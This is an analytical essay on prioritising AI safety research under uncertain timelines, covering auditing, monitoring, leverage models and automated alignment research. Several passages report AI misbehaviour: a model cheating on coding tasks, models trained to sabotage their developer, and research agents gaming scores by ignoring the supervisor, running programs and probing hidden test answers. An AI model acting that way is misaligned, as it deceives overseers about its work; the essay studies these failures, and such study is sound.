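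Some of the first-layer work is slow. Hobbhahn warns that certain security measures may take several years to develop and will be ready in time only if companies start before the measures seem necessary. By July 2026, Anthropic doubted that using isolated networks for security was feasible in the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

Hobbhahn compares the plan to adding brakes to a car before anyone has thought about airbags or seatbelts. He admits that the plan may be inconsistent, since a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse to make sacrifices to keep its models' reasoning readable. One commenter found the plan's assumption that governments will not act in time reasonable, but pointed out that it leaves out work that could make them more likely to act, or to act well. A plan built around governments would put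 more effort into demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials and preparing for emergencies.

Monitoring has moved quickly since early 2025, when Hobbhahn thought that nobody had tried very hard to make simple monitors work. His list of posts includes July 2025 research on monitors for scheming, and *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Watcher, a product that checks coding agents in real time. Going from research to product took less than ten months, close to the timescale of the one-year monitoring tool in the funder's example. Apollo's researchers are also studying whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail, questions that may take longer to answer.

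### Catching and correcting mistakes

Most near-term work needs to explain how a company could align a model without first understanding alignment. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman, proposes trial and error. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

The company starts with a model trained on a large body of text, and trains it further to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points it audits the model with many methods, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the company looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier version, changes the training and tries again. Once the model passes, the company releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it. If the same failure keeps coming back, the company changes its plan and explains why alignment looks so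 hard.

Bowman's case for making this a top priority depends on four claims: tests can probably detect serious misalignment before it does irreversible harm; ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model; ordinary training can also produce an adequately aligned one; and researchers are unlikely to learn, in the short term, how to predict which training attempts will succeed. A funder who rejects the last claim has much more reason to pay for theory.

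Individual tests don't have to be very good if they fail independently. Suppose a company uses six tests, and each misses a dangerously misaligned model 30% of the time. All six will miss it only about 0.07% of the time if their misses are independent, but 30% of the time, the same as a single test, if they all have the same blind spot.

Repeated attempts create another problem, because the company keeps training until a model passes. Suppose the combined tests miss 10% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 9% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If nine in ten attempts do, the figure is 47%. The safety of the process therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Bowman thinks a company with a full set of excellent tests might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm,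 but that with only two or three tests, a handful of repetitions could let a dangerous model through.

The failures that Anthropic has described so far had fairly ordinary causes. Audits of early versions of Claude 3.7 found it cheating on coding tasks, and changes to training partly fixed this. Bowman later described a potentially serious fault that survived fairly substantial safety training. At least part of the cause was a typo in a configuration file, and the team had left out training data it had already prepared. These cases support the claim that trial and error works on present models, though they would not include any fault that tests failed to detect.

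Anthropic has since turned much of the proposal into routine work. It built automated auditing agents, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of them found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A human auditor working with an auditing agent caught all three, while the agent alone caught one.

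Anthropic also began assessing the risk from models it had already released. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by these models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR independently reviewed the report. According to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Working with real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, which is a reason to do such work before it becomes urgent. Anthropic now publishes these reports periodically. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), welcomed them, though some of the August edition's disclosures were alarming.

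### Measures that are ready at any time

Google DeepMind was less certain about dates but reached a similar position. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. They wanted an "anytime" approach of measures that a company could add to its existing training and deployment at short notice. They recognised that foundational work might bring greater safety benefits, but left it out of the paper because it could take many years.

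Planning this way requires some confidence about what AI will look like. Shah and colleagues expect companies to keep improving AI through more computing power, more data and better algorithms, partly because so much money and expertise is already committed to that approach. They look about five years ahead and expect to revise the plan as they go. They also assume that capabilities grow fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increase. If so, researchers can test safety measures on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without having to solve alignment for arbitrarily powerful AI.

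Smooth progress could still be fast. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could grow very quickly, and several generations of models could pass in a few months. Each step would be small, but people would have little time to study it. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI to do a growing share of the safety work as well.

The team has since moved closer to Google's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they used to prefer ideas that might scale to superintelligence. They avoided the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. They now think current models are probably similar enough to the AI systems that will greatly speed up AI research that progress on current models will carry over to those systems. If timelines are short, near-future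 Gemini models may do that research themselves.

The change affected what the team studied. Its interpretability researchers had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. When they tried the method on practical tasks, the results were mostly negative, and they moved most of their effort elsewhere. One alternative was probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and can flag misuse. Researchers on a long programme without practical tests might have taken much longer to find out that their main method was disappointing.

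Near-term work can still be slow to put into practice. Hobbhahn noted that simple probes cost almost nothing to run, but Shah and Farquhar found that installing them was complex because probes affect many parts of Google's software. Shah and Farquhar credit Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for assessing and reducing severe risks, with prompting the company to start on such measures well before it needed them.

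### Whether the field is already crowded

If most safety researchers already focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early, the next grant may do more good elsewhere. In his essay on broad timelines, Ord suspected that people working on AI risk were betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he was unsure because nobody has a full picture of the work. The shift at DeepMind since 2025 fits his suspicion.

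Supporters can answer that late scenarios will also receive all the effort of later years. If 400 of the 500 people in the earlier example spent the first decade preparing for early arrival, that scenario would get 4,000 person-years. The late scenario would still get more: 1,000 in the first decade and 5,000 in the second. But this answer does not cover projects whose steps must be done one after another over many years.

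Crowding is a more serious problem for some kinds of near-term work. Companies need monitors and audits for their own products and will pay for many of them. In early 2025 Hobbhahn called better monitoring neglected, but by mid-2026 Apollo was selling or preparing to sell monitoring to users of coding agents, and DeepMind was building it into Google's internal agents. A philanthropist who funded another general-purpose monitor then might have paid for something that would have existed anyway. Independent tests of companies' claims may be a better use of the money, because companies have less reason to pay for results that could embarrass them.

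### Dependence on present models

Near-term work is easiest to target when AI stays much the same, so it is vulnerable if AI changes. The clearest example is work that depends on readable reasoning. Hobbhahn's preferred defence is to monitor what models write as they think, which fails if new models reason in a form people cannot follow. In that case, he would make other safeguards the main defence. DeepMind researchers are also preparing for this change. They have developed a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and have applied their methods to a model that generates text differently from most current systems.

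Samuel Albanie worked on the assumptions behind DeepMind's approach to AGI safety. In the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, he told Daniel Filan that replacing the transformer, the design behind current language models, would not break those assumptions, but that copying human brains into computers would. He also said that DeepMind keeps some variety in its research because timelines are uncertain, even though some of that research would make little sense if progress were very fast.

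A change in ability may be harder to deal with than a change in design. Bowman expects his approach to start failing once models are far better than people at reasoning, because alignment may then need new research and a model may get around the tests in ways no human tester would have thought of. DeepMind's argument that its work will carry over also covers only the systems that will speed up AI research, not much stronger ones. Bowman and Hobbhahn both expect early AI systems that can do research to do much of the remaining work, if people can trust them. If those systems are good at engineering but poor at the conceptual parts of alignment, a field that had spent its last few years on monitors and audits would have little theory to give them.

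## The case for keeping long projects in the portfolio

Other people want the field to keep funding theory and other slow work, even though AI may overtake much of it. They can hold this view even if they expect advanced AI soon. They argue that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that a few slow projects would do so much good if it arrived later that they justify a substantial risk of finishing too late.

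Toby Ord made this case in his March 2026 Forethought essay on broad timelines. Greenblatt accepts much of it but still thinks most people should focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early. So they mainly disagree about how much slow projects gain from extra time and how much leverage people give up by choosing them.

### From disagreement to a wide distribution

Ord starts from the disagreement among well-informed people. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for AI that can do all remote work. Anyone confident in a narrow range of years has to believe that nearly everyone who disagrees has read the evidence less well. Ord thinks that belief is unreasonable, because when equally informed people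 disagree, the other side turns out to have read the evidence better about half the time.

Many individual forecasters are also unsure. Kokotajlo's distribution is wide, and the 80% interval of every leading estimate in a 2023 Epoch AI summary spanned at least 50 years. Ord's 80% interval runs from three years to 100.

Ord warns against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date suits existing policy, as a government minister might. Ord compares this to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts also think it may not. The other is to wait until the date becomes clearer. Ord expects it to stay unclear until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude and hurried responses will be possible.

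He concludes that people should prepare for several possible arrival dates at once. They should put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to hedge against early arrival, but he wants people who already work on AI risk to add projects that will be useful only if AI takes longer.

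Because the world will look different later, Ord would put less effort into approaches that depend on today's companies and politicians, and be more open to ones that could not work yet. He also worries that if people spend years warning that AI is about to transform the world and it hasn't by 2035, they may have little credibility or influence left when it does.

Ord's argument supports a wide distribution better than it supports a median of 2038. After the November revisions, someone could accept everything Ord says about disagreement and still choose a wide distribution with a median of 2029 and a long tail. A project finishing in 2031 would then keep less than half its value.

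### What slow projects can gain

Ord's examples of slow work include founding a research field or an organisation, foundational research, doctoral study and training students. He concedes that quicker options would beat most of these over three years. Over longer periods, some of the slower work can do better because its effects compound.

In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later more than 10,000 people had joined, and Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

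Another year of growth raises a project's expected value only if the growth outpaces the risk that AI arrives first. If the project's value grows by a fraction *g* each year and the yearly chance that AI arrives, the hazard, is *h*, then (1 + *g*) × (1 − *h*) must be greater than 1. Growth therefore has to exceed 4.6% a year at a hazard of 4.4%, and 25% a year at a hazard of 20%. In Forethought's note on leverage, MacAskill and Mia Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, at 10–25% a year. A safety field growing at that pace would gain from more time at the lower hazard but would at best break even at the higher one.

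Ord's examples are also all successes, and he does not say how many similar ventures failed. None of his examples is technical research. An organisation can grow by recruiting members, but a theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals grows in value only if it is right and other researchers can build on it.

### A book that takes five years

Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought artificial general intelligence might be too close. He now considers the book one of the best things he has done, as he often meets people who work on these risks because they read it. For some time after writing it, he believed it was too late to write another.

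He changed his mind after working out the odds. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for readers to respond. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so a book that would be worth 100 units with no deadline has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80.

The result depends on the 1-in-5 estimate, and Lifland and colleagues put the chance of a similar milestone before 2028 at 35–65%. To apply their November forecasts to a book that pays off in late 2031, a funder must also estimate how likely the milestone is after 2027 if it hasn't been reached by then. The table covers two cases, one where the yearly hazard falls to 10% and one where it stays at the rate implied by the forecast for 2027.

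| Assumption | Chance that AI comes within five years | Value the book keeps | Needed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Even odds | 50% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 35% before 2028, then 10% a year | 57% | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 65% before 2028, then 10% a year | 77% | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 35% before 2028, same rate afterwards | 85% | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 65% before 2028, same rate afterwards | 99% | 0.01 | 100 |

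Even someone who accepts the 65% figure could reasonably fund a very promising five-year project if they expect the hazard to fall after 2027, but if they expect it to stay as high, almost no slow project is worth starting. The assumption about later years therefore matters as much as the forecast for 2027.

The November forecasts leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which could change the answer. In the last row, a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough for the book to take effect would raise the value it keeps from 0.01 to about 0.21 and lower the advantage it needs from 100 to about 4.8.

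More broadly, Ord guesses that if a person's best option, ignoring AI timelines, would take 5 to 10 years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time once they took timelines into account. He reasons that people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

By Ord's dates, a ten-year project keeps a little under 60% of its value, so it has to be about 1.7 times as good as an immediate one to match it. Whether half of such projects meet that threshold depends on how much people's options differ in value, and Ord offers no data on this. People may also overestimate these differences, because the option that looks best is often one whose value they have exaggerated, and a slow project gives them little early evidence to correct the mistake.

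### When leverage reverses the answer

Ord recognises that the chance of finishing too late is only one consideration. He says that how neglected AI safety is today sometimes matters more.

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* gives an example in which it is larger. Someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036 and make no difference after that. If they simply assume that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equals five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

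Multiplier then replaces the single date with an estimate, endorsed by Greenblatt, of when the most important decisions about AI will be made. The estimate places 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. Without the degree, the person's work up to 2036 scores 15 + 45 = 60. With the degree, they miss the first period but score 1.4 × 45 = 63, which is slightly better.

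In the last step, Multiplier adds leverage by assuming that a person's work matters three times as much before 2029 as from 2029 to 2036. The score without the degree rises to 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, well above the score with it, which stays at 63.

The multiplier of three comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and Multiplier warns that it could be completely wrong. But the two options tie when early work has 1.2 times the leverage of later work, so any multiplier above that is enough to rule out the degree.

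A slow investment with a larger payoff would still be worthwhile. With early leverage at three, the degree would break even if it doubled the person's later effectiveness and come out well ahead if it tripled that effectiveness. This agrees with Ord's view that long projects are most worthwhile when they aim for a very big payoff. Even after Multiplier's adjustment, which also cuts the leverage of work after 2036 to a third, about 56% of the weight falls in 2029 or later, so a portfolio that followed those weights would contain a good deal of work for later scenarios.

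### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

In a January 2026 Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor examine leverage in more detail. They compare how much good the same effort would do if companies fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each scenario is.

Their model has two quantities. *P* is the probability that AI does not take over, and *V* is the value of the future if it doesn't. If a future under AI takeover counts as zero, the expected value of the future is *P* × *V*. People can therefore improve the future in two ways:

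**takeover impact = increase in *P* × *V***

**trajectory impact = increase in *V* × *P***

Most alignment research aims at takeover impact, while work to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power aims at trajectory impact. Many projects aim at both, and for these the increase in *V* is multiplied by the new, higher *P*.

The usual arguments that early scenarios have more leverage concern the increase in *P*. MacAskill and Taylor reply that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. They estimate that *V* in the 2035 scenario is 30–50% higher than in the 2027 scenario and 55–90% higher than in the 2045 scenario.

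If a researcher's work would reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, it would have to reduce that risk by about 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good by Taylor's estimates, or about 1.5 by MacAskill's, because the future is less valuable in the 2027 scenario. A 2-point reduction in the 2027 scenario would therefore do more good than a 1-point reduction in the 2035 scenario by either set of estimates.

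The break-even point changes once the probabilities are included. If the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one, work aimed at 2027 needs to reduce risk by only about 0.65 to 0.8 points to match a 1-point reduction in 2035. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, while Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%. With odds like these, the extra value of the future in 2035 would often be too small to decide what to work on.

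### The inputs behind the estimate

MacAskill and Taylor each calculated *V* by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the problems in the rows above have not occurred. The product is the chance of a nearly ideal future, because they treat any one of these problems as very likely to rule it out.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
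|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those with power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

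Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Taylor's 2027 figure assumes an 85% chance that the United States gains a decisive lead over other countries, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. It also assumes a 10% chance that China gains such a lead, and about a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 24%. For 2035, the coup risk in the United States falls to 10% because takeoff (the rise from human-level to far stronger AI) is slower and the world is better prepared. But China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 30%, which offsets most of that reduction in risk.

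The values row covers whether enough people with power would, after careful reflection, come to want something close to the best future. The last row covers people locking in their values too early, losing important ideas, or failing to reach good compromises with those who want something else.

The note gives 0.14 as the product of Taylor's four inputs for 2045, but they multiply to 0.157. With the correct product, the future is worth about 75% more in Taylor's 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, rather than 93% more.

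The two lower rows, values and reflection, account for most of the results. If their figures were the same in 2027 as in 2035, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to about 4% by Taylor's estimates and 6% by MacAskill's. The same change for 2045 would leave 2035 ahead by only 8–10%. These two rows are also the hardest to estimate. Taylor called the numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection.

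MacAskill's figures for good enough values are less than a third of Taylor's, partly because he thinks the standard may be demanding. This gap doesn't affect the comparison, because only the ratio between scenarios matters. MacAskill's ratio of 2035 to 2027 is 1.22, close to Taylor's 1.14. But small changes to one scenario would overturn the result. If MacAskill had put good enough values at 25% instead of 16% in 2027 and kept his other figures the same, the advantage of 2035 would disappear.

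MacAskill and Taylor write that they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first if they had made their estimates on another day. For them, the main lesson is that people should count the value of the future at all. The estimates are too weak to justify a funder's preference for 2035, but they are a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that early scenarios have more leverage.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

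Takeover impact depends on both the value of the future and how far people can reduce the risk. How far they can reduce it depends on whether they offer labour or money.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if AI comes early. There would be no time to train others, so skilled people would be scarce. Money would be plentiful by comparison, since a field with only a year or two left could not usefully spend tens of billions of dollars.

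With more time, funders could build organisations and train staff. If takeoff were slow, they might also be able to use large numbers of AI systems that do research as well as people do and stay under human control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035. By then, eight years of growth at 10–25% a year would also have multiplied the field's resources by between two and six, although governments and other donors would probably be spending more too, leaving fewer good opportunities.

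Trajectory impact is a reason to focus on still later dates, because AI takeover is probably less likely if the world has longer to prepare, which makes an improvement in *V* more likely to matter. If takeover risk were 30% with early arrival and 5% with late arrival, the same improvement would be worth 0.95 ÷ 0.70 = 1.36 times as much in the late scenario. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people working to improve *V* focus on dates such as 2045. This argument gives little support to the applicant with the alignment theory, whose work mainly reduces takeover risk.

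Focusing on 2035 is also different from funding long projects, because a funder could keep the money until 2033 and then pay for monitors suited to the AI systems of that time. The case for funding the theory now depends on whether its steps must be done in order, or whether other people will need years to build on it. Long projects that meet neither condition could start later.

### Playing to your outs

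Pessimists have another reason to keep long projects. In card games, an "out" is a card that would rescue a losing hand, and a player who can't win without one should play as if it will come. Delaney applies this idea to AI in *What timelines to act on*. People who are very likely to fail if AI comes early may do more good by preparing for later scenarios in which they could succeed.

Delaney refers to a logistic success curve, which can quantify this. In the simplest version, a given amount of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, slightly above 1, in every scenario. The probability of success, *p*, then rises by an amount proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50% and close to zero when *p* is near 0% or 100%.

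The pessimist in the earlier example puts the risk at 95% in the early scenario and 50% in the late one, so the formula gives 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the early scenario and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the late one. Effort on the late scenario does about five times as much good if that scenario occurs. An optimist who puts the risks at 30% and 5% gets 0.21 and 0.0475, so early work does more than four times as much good. Delaney calls the optimist's reasoning "firefighting" because people who follow it work where most of the remaining danger is.

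Even the pessimist should switch to work aimed at early arrival if early arrival is likely enough. With those risks, the two scenarios deserve equal effort when the chance of early arrival is 84%. If "early" means within five years, the November forecasts imply a chance below 84% if the hazard drops to 10% after 2027, and above 84% if the hazard continues at the same rate. The calculation also assumes that effort changes the odds equally in both scenarios, whereas neglectedness would favour the early one.

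A pessimist can also try to make the late scenario more likely. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. Slowing AI down would give long-term research time to finish, and that research would put the delay to good use. Mowshowitz advises that any plan should need no more time than 2027 allows, but should not fail if AI takes longer. A single long project cannot meet the first condition, but a portfolio that also contains quick work can meet both.

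Delaney finds the arguments for early scenarios slightly stronger overall, and suggests focusing on 30th-percentile timelines, meaning the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Under Ord's distribution that date is around 2033, which leaves enough time to finish a theory that takes five years. Under the November forecasts it falls before 2028, which does not.

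Delaney adds that people with identical forecasts should still specialise. Staff at leading AI companies can act on very early scenarios, while school pupils can mostly only prepare for later ones. The mathematician who wants to develop the theory might be poor at building monitors, so the theory could be the best use of their time even on fairly short timelines. The funder's decision is harder because the same money could go to an engineer who builds monitors well.

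## The case for long-term research that AI systems can finish

In the spring of 2025, Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people should keep working on theories they have no hope of finishing themselves, because AI systems may finish them. Nesov was rejecting an assumption behind the cases for both quick and slow work, that a slow project is mostly lost if AI overtakes it.

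The argument depends on handoff, the point at which AI systems take over most alignment research from people. Somebody will then have to decide what the systems should work on. If mathematicians have already spent three years on a theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals, people can give the systems the definitions, partial results and failed attempts from that work and ask them to continue. If nobody has started, people must rely more on the systems' own judgment about which theory to build, before they know how far to trust it.

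Nesov thought this applied most clearly to decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason and pursue goals. Humans might need decades to make these subjects practical, whereas monitoring is already useful. Ord's case for long projects depends on a good chance that AI arrives late, but Nesov's holds even for someone who is sure it will arrive soon.

### What handoff does to the formula

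In the base formula, a theory that would take people ten years to develop has no value if transformative AI arrives in year four. If AI systems can finish the theory, its completion date depends on when people hand it over and how long the systems then need. The speed of human researchers matters much less in that case, and the theory may be finished sooner if transformative AI arrives early.

Let *S* be the survival probability of the project if only humans work on it. Let *q* be the chance that, if AI comes first, AI systems finish the theory in time for people to use it, and do so because of the earlier human work. Then:

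**share of value kept = *S* + (1 − *S*) × *q***

The table gives the advantage that a ten-year theory needs over an immediate project, using the same two hazards as before.

| *q* | Needed advantage, 20% a year | Needed advantage, 20% within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.48 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.22 |

Handoff makes the biggest difference to people who expect AI soon. If someone sees no chance of humans finishing in time, the needed advantage is 1 ÷ *q*. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, which matches a *q* of 0.1.

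For *q* to be high, four things must be likely. AI systems must become capable of this kind of research before they or their successors become too dangerous to use. Somebody must give them the computing power, people must be able to check the result, and the human groundwork must have made a difference. If each has an even chance, given the ones before it, *q* is about 0.06. At the higher hazard, the theory must then be about six times as good as an immediate project.

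The groundwork saves less time than it may seem. Suppose AI systems work 20 times as fast as people on the theory's four two-year problems. The AI would need 4.8 months to solve all four, or 3.6 months if people had solved the first before handoff, so two years of human effort would save about five weeks. Five weeks might matter a great deal in an emergency, but most of the groundwork's value has to come from giving the AI a better direction or helping people judge what it produces.

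### Choosing work to hand over

Expecting AI to finish a project changes which parts of it people should do first. One commenter on Nesov's post advised delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap. A funder could likewise save some money to buy AI labour later. Another commenter thought the most important things to prepare were a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it could ever work.

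*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) gives a reason for these priorities. Empirical alignment research, which means designing and running experiments towards a given goal, needs nearly the same abilities as research to make AI more capable. AI companies are already automating that, so nobody needs to speed it up. Conceptual research, which means working out what the goal should be and how to measure progress towards it, is harder to automate because there is no clear signal of success. Cotton-Barratt counts designing tests and measurements as conceptual research. A good measurement becomes more valuable as experiments become easier to run, because many AI agents can work on improving it at once.

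Researchers also need taste, or judgment about which theorems are worth proving and which experiments are worth running. They mostly acquire it through long experience and close mentoring, so little of it is written down. People could write down more of it, collect examples of good and bad judgment as training data, or build tests of conceptual research for AI systems to improve on.

The mathematician who applied to the funder might therefore spend the first two years stating all four problems precisely and finding the simplest case of each in which somebody could recognise a correct answer, instead of trying to solve the first problem. They would also record which approaches had failed and why they chose one definition over another, which journals rarely publish. A funder could pay for this stage alone and decide about the rest later.

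### Resolution

The largest effort to combine theory with automation is Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously held the same post at UK AISI. The founding team came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn.

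In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the organisation's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. The grant is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

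Resolution is starting its work before handoff. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to spend heavily on AI labour from the start, with people and models building up results together. Much of the early work will be mundane, such as writing instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check the work of another company's model.

Resolution's founders doubt that AI companies' experiments can give much confidence about superintelligence in advance, and they want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over. One example is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one for neural networks. It hopes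 to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, and then to make real training methods fit those assumptions as closely as possible.

Irving described one of the open problems in a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that the honest side has the advantage. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with people arguing about physics problems. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, which did not persuade the judge.

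Nobody has a good solution, but Irving says the problem is easy to state mathematically. That makes it a good problem to hand off to AI systems, because people already understand how the method fails and a proof could show whether a new set of rules avoids that failure.

Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a model that tries to prove a theorem gets a clear signal of success or failure. Resolution plans to use experiments as a second filter to catch false results that get past the proof stage.

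In the same interview, Irving said he thought superintelligence would most likely arrive in two to three years but could take ten. Resolution concedes that all of its research bets could fail and that automation may not work in time. It would also count a convincing demonstration that alignment is very hard as a useful result, and it stayed independent of AI companies partly so that it could publicise such a result widely. The grant shows that a major funder finds the plan plausible, but the organisation is only six months old and has not yet shown that AI systems can do the theoretical work it wants.

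### Experiments with AI researchers

The best evidence on whether AI can do alignment research comes from two experiments at Anthropic in 2026. In both, people chose the problem and how to score the results, and AI agents did most of the remaining work.

The April experiment was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers that the method recovers. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

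In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23 on a set of judgments about which chat response is better. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing code and findings, and scored 0.97 within five days for about $18,000.

The agents' methods did not always work in new settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

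The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. In coding, where agents had to predict whether programs were correct, they ran the programs to find out. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. The researchers disqualified these entries and tried to close the loopholes, but the agents found new ones.

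Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. For each idea, an agent wrote a short paper before seeing any results, then trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator.

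The evaluator used three to five tests per fault. For each test, it measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method closed. It then combined the results with a geometric mean, which made it hard to win by mastering a single test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average, and a method that closed none of the gap on one test would score zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

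The agents' best method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the AI, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

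In a further test that was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version's alignment score, which covered only the ten faults, reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

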